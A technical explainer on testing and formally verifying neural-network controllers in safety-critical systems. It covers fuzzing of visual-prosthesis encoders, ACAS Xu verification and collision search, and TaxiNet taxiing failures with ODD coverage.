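Suppose a retinal encoder sends 700 µA through one electrode for 1 ms per phase, at 50 Hz. The two phases fit easily within the 20 ms period, but the charge per phase is 700 µA × 1 ms = 0.7 µC, which is 11% above the limit. Shortening each phase to 0.8 ms reduces the charge to 0.56 µC, which is within the limit. However, nine electrodes sending this pulse together draw 6.3 mA, which exceeds the limit on total current, and checking each electrode separately would miss this.

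The limits also serve as the test oracle, so a short program can check the pulses for any image without a human label or a second network for comparison.

The limits are less certain than the arithmetic. The charge limit for the Argus II follows from a limit on charge density and the size of its electrodes, so it applies to the simulated 15-by-15 array only if its electrodes are the same size. *Stress-Based Assessment of Bio-Inspired Phosphene Vision Encoding* points out that tissue growing around an implant can change the effective thresholds over time. Downing and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with each of ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ lowered by 10%, because some patients may tolerate less.

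### The fuzzing loop

Fuzzing means running a program on many randomly altered inputs to see whether it fails. In coverage-guided fuzzing, the tool also keeps the altered inputs that produced new behaviour and alters them again. Downing and colleagues start with a small set of images, the seed set, and repeat these steps:

1. The tool picks an image from the seed set.
2. It makes ten altered copies, each with one random change, such as a shift, a rotation, blur, added noise, or a different brightness or contrast.
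3. It runs the encoder on each copy and checks the pulses. If they break a limit, the tool saves the copy in a list of violations.
4. It calculates how much coverage the seed set would have with the copy added. If coverage rises, the copy joins the seed set.
5. It goes back to step 1, until it has used up its budget of tests.

Step 4 allows small changes to add up. Suppose an image produces 50% of the permitted charge on some electrode. A brighter copy might reach 80%, which is safe but new, so the tool keeps it. Shifting the brighter copy might then raise the charge to 110%. Without step 4, a single change to the original image would have to raise the charge from 50% to above the limit.

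The loop needs only the encoder's inputs and outputs, so a hospital or regulator could run it on a manufacturer's encoder without access to the weights. The article describes step 1 as favouring images that have led to violations, but its formula, adapted from the earlier tool DeepHunter, lowers an image's chance of selection each time the tool picks it. It is unclear which rule the tool follows, so anyone repeating the experiment would need to check the published code.

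### Coverage of limits and of outputs

The loop works with any coverage measure, and the measure chosen determines which images remain after step 4. Downing and colleagues proposed six new measures, two of which did best.

Violation-proportion coverage (VO-KMVP) records how close the tests come to each limit, and how far they go beyond it. For an output y, let α(y) be the quantity that a constraint limits, and c the limit. The ratio α(y)/c is below 1 for safe pulses and above 1 for a violation. The tool divides a range of ratios into K equal bins and counts the bins that at least one test has reached:

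VP(S) = [Σ_v bins(v) + Σ_w Σ_i bins(w, i)] / (K × |A| + K × |E| × |I|)

S is the set of tests. The first sum runs over the constraints v in A, which apply to the whole array, and the second over the constraints w in E, which apply to each electrode i in the set I. The function bins gives the number of bins reached.

With ten bins between 0 and 2, a number chosen only for illustration, the 0.7 µC pulse has a ratio of 1.11 and falls in the bin from 1.0 to 1.2. Another image that puts 0.74 µC on the same electrode falls in the same bin and doesn't count as new, while 0.8 µC would reach the next bin. The same 0.7 µC on a different electrode would also count as new. The retinal encoder has two constraints for the whole array and two for each of its 225 electrodes, giving 10 × 2 + 10 × 2 × 225 = 4,520 bins. Only 20 of these concern total current or the number of active electrodes, so the search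 gets very little reward for exploring those two limits.

Output coverage (VO-KMOC) ignores the limits. It takes the range of each output value on a sample of images, divides the range into K bins, and counts the ones reached:

OC(S) = Σ_o bins(o) / (K × |O|)

O is the set of output values. The retinal encoder outputs a frequency, a duration and an amplitude for each electrode, for a total of 675 values. The idea is the same as in k-multisection neuron coverage, but applied to the pulses instead of the neurons.

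Counting each value separately can miss dangerous combinations. A pulse of 700 µA for 0.2 ms carries 0.14 µC, and a pulse of 100 µA for 1 ms carries 0.1 µC. Together they cover the bins for high amplitude and long duration, so a later pulse with both, carrying 0.7 µC, adds no output coverage. The tool would still record it as a violation, but would not keep the image for further changes. Violation-proportion coverage avoids this problem because it counts the product of amplitude and duration. The FDA's *Investigational Device Exemption (IDE) Guidance for Retinal Prostheses* (2013) raises a similar concern about human trials, and recommends that sponsors describe how the maximum values of the stimulation settings will overlap on a single electrode.

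### What the comparison found

Downing and colleagues compared the six new measures with five kinds of neuron coverage and four simple strategies that used no coverage. Of the simple strategies, one kept none of the altered images, one kept all of them, one used completely random images, and one made small changes to the image with the most violations. The team ran each strategy six times, three starting from the encoder's own training images and three from ImageNet photographs, and averaged the results over three simulated users. Every strategy got the same running time, so those with measures that were slow to calculate had time for fewer tests.

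The strategies were judged by the number and diversity of the violations they found. A count alone is misleading, because a tool can find one image that produces an impossible pulse and then make thousands of nearly identical copies. The local strategy did this. On a scale where the other strategies mostly lie between 0 and 1, it scored 1.60 for violations and −0.78 for diversity on the retinal encoder, and 2.80 and −0.94 on the cortical encoder. A developer would learn little from the extra violations, since one repair might remove them all.

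Diversity had two parts. One was how much the images differed, according to features from a separate image network. The other was how much the amplitudes and the sizes of the violations varied across the electrodes. Downing and colleagues then averaged the scores for number and diversity. These are the combined scores from the runs with limits lowered by 10%, where the ranking matched the main experiment:

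| Strategy | Retinal encoder | Cortical encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Violation-proportion coverage | 0.93–0.98 | 0.92–0.94 |
| Output coverage | 0.81–0.83 | 0.93–1.01 |
| Best strategy without coverage | 0.49–0.50 (random images) | 0.90–0.93 (keep every altered image) |
| Best neuron coverage | 0.32 | 0.40–0.41 |

The new measures helped a great deal on the retinal encoder. On the cortical encoder, however, keeping every altered image did almost as well as violation-proportion coverage, so most of the benefit there came from changing images repeatedly. The cortical encoder controls only amplitudes, so charge is amplitude times a constant. This may also explain why output coverage did relatively better there, since there were no combinations of amplitude and duration to miss.

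Neuron coverage did worse than random images on the retinal encoder. The comparison gave both methods equal time and used a safety requirement in physical units, so it is stronger evidence against using neuron coverage to guide a search than most earlier studies provide.

The size of the gap is less reliable. Half of the diversity measure rewards variation in amplitudes and violations, which are close to what the winning measures count. Downing and colleagues also tuned their own measures in short trial runs, but took the settings for neuron coverage from earlier work. The combined score can also be high when violations are nearly all alike. This was true of the local strategy, whose two cortical scores average 0.93, about the same as the best measures. Downing and colleagues left it out of the charts as an outlier.

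The most useful result for a developer, which doesn't depend on any of these scores, is that fuzzing made the retinal encoder produce impossible pulses, while none of the 10,000 ordinary test images did. Even if those images were a representative sample, they would only support an upper bound of about 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate. Several of the random changes used in fuzzing are realistic, because a patient's camera will tilt, blur and enter dark rooms, though random pixel noise is less so.

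### Training penalties and clipping

Downing and colleagues also used violation-proportion coverage to compare encoders that other researchers had trained to produce safer pulses. Training penalises a regularised encoder for long pulses or high frequencies, while a clipped encoder has a hard maximum. Validation loss measures how far the predicted percept is from the target image, so lower is better.

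| Retinal encoder | Validation loss | Violations found, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.0625 | |
| Penalty on duration | 0.0703 | Fewer for charge, more for total current |
| Penalty on frequency | 0.0537 | Fewer overall |
| Both penalties | 0.0592 | Fewer impossible pulses, more for charge |
| Clipped frequency | 0.0628 | Largest drop in impossible pulses |

The penalty on frequency improved both safety and the predicted image, but other changes reduced one kind of violation and increased another, probably because the encoder can make a phosphene bright in several ways. If training discourages long pulses, the encoder can raise the amplitude instead, which adds to the total current. Clipping the frequency leaves more time for each pulse, but it can't directly reduce charge or current because frequency does not appear in the other three constraints.

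Validation loss was a poor predictor of these differences. An older version of the retinal encoder, trained on less data, had a loss of only 0.0500, yet the search found more than 500,000 violations of the pulse-timing and charge limits. Among the other five encoders, those with a lower loss tended to violate the total-current limit less often but the charge limit more often.

The cortical encoder's developers had tried two changes. One penalised activity on neighbouring electrodes, and the other assumed during training that neighbouring electrodes strengthen each other's effect. Both reduced the number of outputs with too many active electrodes, but neither eliminated unsafe output.

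One problem with the cortical implant can be found almost without a search, because the design caps the charge at 21.76 nC per electrode, 6.7% above the limit of 20.4 nC. Downing and colleagues found that electrodes that violated the limit tended to be at the cap. Lowering the cap to 20.4 nC would prevent every charge violation, although the dimmer phosphenes might affect the image.

### What a test adds when the device already clips

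Firmware or hardware in an implant normally clips, rescales or drops an encoder's unsafe pulses before they reach the electrodes, which makes it a runtime monitor. This is a serious objection to testing the encoder against these limits. If a few lines of code enforce the limits, engineers can verify those lines thoroughly, and the patient is protected whatever the network outputs. For a requirement of this form, I would trust a verified clip far more than any number of fuzzing tests.

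Downing and colleagues accept that such safeguards prevent immediate harm, but object that they hide whether the encoder was safe. The patient may also notice the correction. Clipping the 0.7 µC pulse to the limit removes 10% of its charge, and the phosphene may look dimmer than intended. The firmware has to weaken all nine electrodes by about 5%, or switch one off, to bring their total current from 6.3 mA to 6 mA. If it drops the whole pattern, the patient sees nothing for a moment. An encoder that often breaks the limits will therefore often show the patient a picture it was not trained or tested to produce.

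Fuzzing gives developers examples of these cases before a patient encounters them. Developers can use the images to retrain the encoder, or run them through the firmware to check that it corrects each kind of violation. Checking the firmware seems especially valuable, because code that clips the current at each electrode separately might not enforce the limit on total current. Downing and colleagues tested only the encoders. They name tests with real hardware as the next step, including tests of heat, the long-term response of tissue, and the electrodes' resistance to current.

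Fuzzing is a search, so it can miss cases. It found no retinal output with more than 100 active electrodes, for instance, but a different set of starting images might lead to one. The count of 500,000 violations also can't be used to estimate how many a patient would encounter in a day. That estimate would require a representative sample of video from people wearing the camera.

Meeting all four limits also doesn't show that the implant helps anyone see, since an encoder that switched off every electrode would pass every test. Validation loss gives some evidence about the image patients would see, but it relies on a model of their perception, so the benefit still has to be established with patients.

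### Covering outputs that change over time

Each implant test uses one image and one set of pulses. In a car or aircraft, the output that matters is usually a signal, such as the car's position in its lane over a minute, so testers need a different list of items to cover.

*What Not to Test (for Cyber-Physical Systems)* (2021) uses the difference between a signal's highest and lowest values as one way to choose among tests. A car that drifts from 0.2 metres left of the lane's centre to 0.3 metres right scores 0.5. A car that stays between 1.0 and 1.5 metres right of the centre gets the same score, although it is much closer to leaving the lane.

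In *Testing cyber-physical systems with explicit output coverage* (2024), from Åbo Akademi University in Finland, the tester writes a list of output requirements in temporal logic, a notation for how signals behave over time, and an algorithm searches for inputs that together satisfy all of them. For a lane-keeping system, the list might include a drift to the left, a drift to the right and a late correction. For each requirement, the algorithm trains a separate generative model to propose inputs that minimise that requirement's score. All the models learn from the same simulations, so a run that fails to produce a left drift can still help the search for a right drift. On a lane-keeping assistant, this method satisfied more of the requirements than two random searches and a version without shared data, and it needed the fewest runs.

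Every item on such a list, unlike the automatic bins for the implant, has a meaning that an engineer can explain, but somebody has to think of the items. *Adaptive Testing for Specification Coverage* (2020) instead derives them from the safety requirement. It converts the requirement into an automaton, a diagram of states and transitions, and steers the system towards parts of the diagram that no test has reached.

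Coverage of this kind can find faults that a direct search for violations misses. Bartocci and colleagues (2025) defined coverage over features of signals and tested it on five simulated systems with ten requirements. It detected faults better than falsification, adaptive random testing and methods that only make outputs more varied.

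## Aircraft collision avoidance and exhaustive checking

In collision avoidance, the right output depends on where the other aircraft is. Each requirement therefore specifies what advice the system must or must not give when the other aircraft is in a certain position and moving in a certain way, unlike the limits on an implant's pulses, which are the same for every image.

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Every second, it compares the motion of its own aircraft, the ownship, with that of a nearby aircraft, the intruder. It then issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second).

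The designers calculated the advisories in advance and stored them in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a size that is a problem for certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017, *Reluplex*). The results below apply only to these networks, which are an early prototype, and not to ACAS Xu systems in general.

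The system has seven inputs. Two of them select the network: the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds). The other five go into the selected network:

| Input | Symbol | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | ρ | 0 to 60,760 feet |
| Direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | θ | −π to π |
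| Heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | ψ | −π to π |
| Speed of the ownship | v_own | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Speed of the intruder | v_int | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |

Each network has six layers of 50 ReLU neurons and outputs a score for each advisory. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

### One rule as a region

Because every input is a physical quantity, an engineer can write "the intruder is straight ahead and coming towards us" as a range for each number. Nobody knows how to write "a pedestrian is on the crossing" as ranges of pixel values. Katz and colleagues wrote the head-on rule like this:

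1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960

For every input in this region, the score for "clear of conflict" must not be the lowest. In this region, the intruder is within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction. The rule applies to 42 of the networks. The other three handle encounters in which the last advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will keep their vertical separation for about a minute or more.

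To prove the rule, a solver looks for a counterexample, an input in the region for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. If it shows that none exists, the rule holds for every input in the region.

The ReLU neurons make this hard. Without them the network would be a single linear formula, and linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, could answer the question quickly. A ReLU neuron is active when its sum is positive and inactive when it is negative. The neuron is linear in each case, so a solver can split the problem in two and solve each part separately.

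A network with one input and two neurons, adapted from an example by Katz and colleagues, shows why splitting helps:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 2

Suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 2.5. A quick check bounds each neuron separately. The first can output at most 2 and the second at most 1, so y is at most 3, which isn't enough to prove the requirement. Splitting on the first neuron gives two cases. If x is positive, the second neuron outputs zero and y = x, which is at most 2. If x is zero or negative, the first neuron outputs zero and y = −x, which is at most 1. The requirement holds in both cases, so it holds for every allowed input.

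With 300 neurons, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, avoids checking most of them. It temporarily allows a neuron's input and output to be inconsistent, then repairs them, and splits into cases only after five repairs to the same neuron. It also keeps narrowing the range each value can take. If x in the example lay between 0.5 and 2, the first neuron would always be active and the second always inactive, so no split would be necessary. Katz and colleagues found that Reluplex often had to split on only about 10% of the neurons.

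Reluplex proved the head-on rule for all 42 networks in just under eight hours. On average, each network took 11 minutes and 1,240 splits.

### From days to two minutes

Katz and colleagues tested ten rules in all. These seven show the range of results:

| Rule | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for clear of conflict stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours for the proofs |
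| Same situation: clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
| Intruder ahead and approaching: not clear of conflict | 42 | All proved | 7.8 hours |
| Intruder ahead, flying the same way but slower: not clear of conflict | 42 | All proved | 3.5 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| Large vertical separation, last advisory weak left: weak left or clear of conflict | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |
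| Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Timed out | |

Katz and colleagues judged the 35 violations of the second rule acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, even for a distant intruder, which meant the rule was too strict. The violation after a weak left turn was a real discrepancy between the network and the lookup table, which simulations had also shown, and the remedy was to retrain the network. A solver can find both kinds of violation, but engineers have to decide which ones matter for safety.

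Solvers have become much faster since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 186 combinations of these rules and networks, each with a time limit of 116 seconds. Three of the 13 competing tools solved all 186, proving that the network obeys the rule in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 47. A deliberately simple tool, entered as a baseline, solved half of them.

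The tools can also solve problems on larger networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 160 of 200 problems about image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters; an ACAS Xu network has about 13,000. The organisers of that test had already removed the problems that a basic method could prove. But each problem was only to determine whether small changes to the pixels of one photograph could change its label. Such a proof is narrower than a proof of the head-on rule, which covers every encounter of a certain kind.

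One way around this is to put an image generator in front of the network. In another of the competition's tests, a generator takes a distance and four random values and produces a camera image of a car at that distance. A second network then estimates the distance from the image, much like the gap estimator in cruise control. The combined network has only five inputs, so the solver can check a statement about distance instead of pixels, and two tools settled 20 of the 21 questions. The proofs cover only images the generator can produce, so someone still has to show that these resemble real camera images.

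The solvers can be wrong. In the main part of the competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that rounding errors mean Reluplex can't strictly guarantee its results. A counterexample is easy to confirm by running the network on it, but a claim that no counterexample exists is much harder to check. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require tools to produce proofs of such claims. Until then, a safety case that relies on such a claim should at least confirm it with a second, independently written tool.

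### Why correct advisories can still lead to a collision

Each proof covers one advisory, but the system is meant to keep aircraft apart over a whole encounter. A network can follow the head-on rule and the aircraft can still collide, because the turn needed to start many seconds earlier. The rule applies only when the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approaching each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the ownship only about 20 feet sideways. For aircraft at the same altitude, anything closer than 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision.

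A closed-loop analysis has to combine the networks with the motion of the aircraft and account for how each advisory helps determine which network is used next. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that no encounter could end in a near collision. Their assumptions favoured the system: the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the ownship keeps its speed and follows every advisory exactly and at once, and the sensors make no errors. A real system would have to cope with delays, noise and an intruder that turns, but a failure under these ideal conditions can't be attributed to sensor error.

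Their method combines two ideas. The first is to round the positions, speeds and headings before they reach the network, initially to steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. The network then receives only a finite number of input combinations, so a computer can run it on every one instead of reasoning about its neurons. In effect, rounding turns the network back into a lookup table without requiring anyone to store the table. The method works for a network of any size or design, as long as it has few input variables.

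The second idea is to start from the collisions and work backwards:

1. Divide all near-collision states into small cells, according to the positions, speeds and heading, the last advisory, and whether the aircraft are also converging vertically. This gave 1,267,200 cells.
2. For each cell, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier states. Keep only the states for which the output is the advisory that leads to the cell.
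4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none are left, no encounter can end in that cell. If one lies more than 60,760 feet from the intruder, where every encounter begins, the steps form a complete path to a collision.

A path found this way might exist only because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran replay it on the original networks without rounding. If the replay doesn't end in a collision, they halve the rounding steps and search again.

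### The collisions

The method usually found collisions in less than a minute, and these collisions also occurred with the original networks. In one encounter, the system commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the ownship was too slow to avoid it. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might prevent such collisions.

In a second, more worrying encounter, the intruder was approaching from behind and the ownship was already moving away from its path. The system turned the ownship back into that path, causing a collision that would not have happened without the system.

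In a third case, which lasted 159 seconds, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the intruder crossed directly behind the ownship, where the input angle θ jumps from −π to π, so the network received a very different number even though the physical situation had hardly changed. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause. A developer could fix it, for example by giving the network the sine and cosine of the angle, which don't jump.

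Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried to prove safety for fast ownships only. With finer rounding, they succeeded for ownship speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof required checking 3.7 million cases, which took about 32 minutes on a large server. The search found another collision at ownship speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second.

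This guarantee is narrow. A thousand feet per second is about 1,100 kilometres per hour, much faster than most drones fly. The proof also applies to the system with rounding, not to the original networks. A developer could build the rounding into the aircraft, usually with a small loss in performance, so that the proof would cover the system in use. The analysis also measures the distance between the aircraft only once per second, but at a closing speed of 2,000 feet per second they cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in half a second. Bak and Tran note that existing methods could extend the analysis to the moments in between.

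Other researchers had worked forwards, calculating all the states an encounter could reach from its starting point. One such analysis, of a simpler system called Horizontal CAS, took 227 processor-hours with each aircraft's speed fixed. Bak and Tran's method proved safety at the same two speeds in about a minute, on a server with 128 virtual processors. The forward analysis could allow for sensor errors, inexact turns and pilot delay, but it overestimates the reachable states, so a collision it finds may not be possible.

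### What random encounters miss

Before this work, the main evidence for the system came from 1.5 million simulated encounters, drawn from statistical models of how aircraft fly. Bak and Tran simulated the same number but chose speeds and angles uniformly at random instead, and repeated the experiment 100 times. When the aircraft were at the same altitude, each batch averaged 17 near collisions. When they were also converging vertically, the average was 0.07, because a near collision then required the right vertical timing too.

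Random simulation also found a narrower range of failures. Across all 150 million runs, the fastest ownship in a same-altitude collision flew at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found such a collision at 882 feet per second. A developer who saw only the random failures might have concluded that a moderately fast ownship was safe.

Neither result gives the collision rate in service, because that requires a representative sample of encounters. The statistical encounter models come closer to providing such a sample. An earlier study estimated the probability of a near collision at about 1 in 10,000 when sensing and control were uncertain.

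Evaluators usually compare the number of near collisions with and without the avoidance system. This is a reasonable test, since no system can avoid a faster intruder that is trying to hit the aircraft. But a system can prevent many collisions and still cause a few new ones, like the one in which the ownship turned back, and these would not be visible in the total. A safety case therefore needs both the rate of near collisions in representative encounters and a search for collisions that the system itself causes. Replaying the failures with the original lookup table would also help show whether the compression introduced them or the table had the same weaknesses.

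A developer with a long list of possible collisions also needs to know which are most likely. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues developed adaptive stress testing for this purpose. It searches simulated encounters for the likeliest paths to a near collision, so its reward has to favour both likely events and small distances. In simplified form:

reward = Σ ln p(xₜ) − penalty

Here xₜ is the random event in step t, such as a sensor error or a change in the intruder's course, and p(xₜ) is its probability. The penalty is zero if the run ends in a near collision, and otherwise grows with the distance by which the aircraft missed each other. The logarithms turn the product of probabilities into a sum, so the search can add up the reward step by step.

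For example, a collision that takes ten events with a probability of 0.5 each scores −6.9. One that takes nine events with a probability of 0.9 each and one with a probability of 0.0001 scores −10.2. The search would rank the first higher because it is about 25 times as likely. This ranking doesn't give a total collision rate, because many unlikely paths can add up to a larger risk than one likely path.

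### Spreading tests over the states of an encounter

Testers can also choose encounters for coverage, which is how widely a set of tests spreads over the possible states of a system, such as the positions of the aircraft. *Coverage Explorer* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) measures this by placing a bell-shaped curve around each state that the tests reach and calculating the total area under the outline of all the curves. Two states that are far apart score about 2. In the paper's example, adding a third state close to one of them raises the score to only about 2.6, because the curves overlap.

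The tool first learns an approximate model of the system from simulations. It then picks a target in an area with little coverage, uses the model to find control inputs that should lead there, and runs them in the real simulator. For ACAS Xu, it steers the intruder towards different targets, which forces the networks to command turns.

Sheikhi and Bak compared it with random inputs and with S-TaLiRo, a falsification tool that takes its requirement as a formula in temporal logic. (For ACAS Xu, they used its Python version.) Each method ran the same number of tests on a given system. These are the average coverage scores over ten rounds:

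| Method | ACAS Xu | Automatic car transmission |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage Explorer | 5,500 | 490 |
| Random inputs | 2,300 | 190 |
| S-TaLiRo | 63.5 | 360 |

Coverage Explorer scored more than twice as high as random inputs on both systems. The falsifier scored very low on ACAS Xu, probably largely because of the formula it was given. The formula required the ownship's sideways position never to be zero, but the ownship normally starts at zero, so almost any run would violate the formula immediately and leave the tool with nothing to search for. On the transmission, where the formula was a real requirement about changing gear, the falsifier covered more than random inputs did.

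The comparison also favours Coverage Explorer because it is the only one of the three methods designed to raise the score. Sheikhi and Bak report no collisions for any method, so the results do not show whether a wider spread of encounters finds more dangerous ones. The collisions that Bak and Tran found would make a good test. Researchers could give each method the same number of simulations and count how many of the known types of collision it finds.

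## Camera-guided taxiing under defined operating conditions

Engineers could describe a dangerous encounter for ACAS Xu as ranges for five numbers, but they cannot describe a camera image of a runway this way. They can still state what the aircraft must do and under which conditions, such as the time of day and the weather. These conditions form the operational design domain (ODD), and the developer must show that the tests cover it.

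TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the centreline, and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A hand-coded controller converts these estimates into a steering angle. Boeing's main requirement is that the aircraft stays within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

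### Four thousand taxi runs

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested TaxiNet in a closed loop with the X-Plane flight simulator, which rendered the camera images and simulated the aircraft's motion. The team varied six parameters:

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Time of day | 6 am to 6 pm |
| Clouds | Six types, from clear to stormy |
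| Rain | None in two thirds of runs, otherwise 25% to 100% on the simulator's scale |
| Starting point along the runway | 0 to 2,000 m |
| Starting distance from the centreline | Up to 8 m on either side |
| Starting heading | Up to 30° from the line |

Researchers call these semantic parameters because each one describes a real-world condition. For example, a failure at 8 am under dark cloud can happen at a real airport.

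Many runs started more than 1.5 metres from the line, so they would have violated Boeing's requirement immediately. For these runs, Fremont and colleagues used a weaker version, which requires the aircraft to come within 1.5 metres of the line during the first ten seconds and stay within that distance until the run ends at 30 seconds. They chose the ranges so that the aircraft could always meet this weaker requirement.

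Each run also received a robustness score, which works like the cost function in a falsification search. For Boeing's original requirement, the score is 1.5 minus the largest deviation in metres, so a negative score means a violation.

In more than 4,000 randomly drawn runs, TaxiNet met the weaker requirement only 55.2% of the time, and in 9.1% of the runs the aircraft left the runway. These figures don't estimate how often it would fail in service, because the team drew times and positions uniformly from their ranges, and few real aircraft begin to taxi 8 metres off the centreline and pointing 30 degrees away from it.

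### Finding the shadow

To find out why the runs failed, Fremont and colleagues plotted the scores against each parameter. TaxiNet did well in the late morning and consistently badly in the early morning, when the light was dim. The aircraft also veered off the runway when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along it. The airport map showed another runway crossing there, and in the simulated images the crossing hid the centreline and edge markings.

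The effect of cloud was harder to explain. At 8 am, TaxiNet did much worse under dark cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did much worse under the clear sky. Brightness could not explain the 2 pm result, because TaxiNet worked very well at noon. Comparing images from different times, the researchers saw that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon, and that clouds made the shadow much fainter.

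They tested this explanation by simulating the same clear day twice, once normally and once with shadows switched off. TaxiNet's performance fluctuated strongly during the afternoon in the normal run, but the fluctuations disappeared without shadows. A simulator is useful here because a real aircraft always casts a shadow on a sunny day.

Finally, the team repeated the failed runs with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the network had caused the failures, not the controller. The experiment did not show how large an error the controller can tolerate. Engineers could measure this by adding gradually larger errors to the true values. The resulting limit would give them a requirement for the network that they could check on recorded images.

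### What retraining changed

Fremont and colleagues then trained new versions of the network on images from the simulator, with the same number of images and the same training settings as before.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random draws from the six parameters | 82% | 3.9% |
| Draws spread evenly over the parameters | 83% | 0.6% |
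| Random draws, with more from the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

With about 4,000 runs per version, chance alone can shift the share of successful runs by about one percentage point, so it could explain the difference between 82% and 83%. The drop in runway departures from 3.9% to 0.6% is far too large to be due to chance.

New training images removed the dependence on time of day and cloud, but the crossing remained a problem. Emphasising it in the training set kept the aircraft on the runway there, although the aircraft still typically strayed several metres from the line, and performance got worse over most of the rest of the runway. In a separate experiment, the team added 20% more images to the set of random draws and continued training. The share of successful runs rose from 82% to 85% when the extra images were ordinary ones, but fell to 73% when they all showed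 the crossing. Developers who retrain on failures therefore have to repeat all the tests, including those that the old version passed.

The training and test images also came from the same simulator and the same runway, so even the 86% is weak evidence of how well TaxiNet would perform at another airport. Fremont and colleagues call a 14% failure rate clearly unacceptable for a safety-critical system, and stress that TaxiNet is a prototype that nobody intends to deploy.

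### Counting the cells of an operating domain

Random draws can leave rare combinations of conditions untested. To see which ones, testers can divide each parameter into ranges, called bins, and count how many combinations of bins contain at least one test. Each combination is a cell. Suppose a team uses three periods of the day, three cloud types, and rain or no rain, which gives 18 cells, and that 39 test runs fall into them like this:

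| Time | Clear, dry | Clear, rain | Overcast, dry | Overcast, rain | Stormy, dry | Stormy, rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–10 am | 4 | – | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 am–2 pm | 9 | – | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2–6 pm | 5 | – | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The runs fill 12 cells. If the team excludes the three cells that combine rain with a clear sky, which are impossible, coverage is 12 of 15, or 80%, and the team can add runs for the three cells that are still empty.

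Removing cells needs care, because declaring empty cells impossible raises the coverage score. Rain rarely falls from a clear sky, but the sun often comes out while the runway is still wet, and the glare may hide the centreline. The grid has no cell for this case because its parameter is falling rain, not runway wetness.

A full cell can also contain failures that the tests missed. If the team adds the starting point along the runway, in four bands of 500 metres, the number of cells rises to 60. The band from 1,000 to 1,500 metres includes the 150 metres where TaxiNet left the runway. A single test at a random point in this band would fill the cell but has a 70% chance of missing that stretch. Narrower bands help but add more cells. The team needs fewer tests if it puts the boundaries where the surroundings change, such as at sunrise or the edges of the crossing, and tests just on either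 side. Testers should also check what happens beyond the outer limits of the ODD. If the limit is 6 pm, the aircraft must work at 5.59 and should not start at 6.01.

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, applied this kind of counting to VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. Five variables describe an encounter: the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the previous advisory. With between 9 and 60 bins for four of them and 100 for altitude, the number of cells is

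100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000.

The team fixed the other aircraft's vertical speed and ignored the previous advisory, which left 192,000 cells. It then removed the ones from which it judged that no collision could follow. If the aircraft can close the vertical gap at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second, and a near collision means a gap below 100 feet, then the largest altitude difference that matters τ seconds before the closest point is

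h_max(τ) = min(1500, 100 + 53.3 τ) feet.

Ten seconds before the closest point this is 633 feet, so the team removed the cell for 800 feet. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically, which left 76,416 cells.

The team's earlier simulations had produced 1.97 million data points. These filled 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, but only 2,001 of the 76,416 that remained, a coverage of 2.62%. Low coverage is unsurprising because the simulations had a different purpose, but it shows that a dataset's size is a poor guide to its spread. The analysis also lists the empty cells, which developers can turn into new scenarios.

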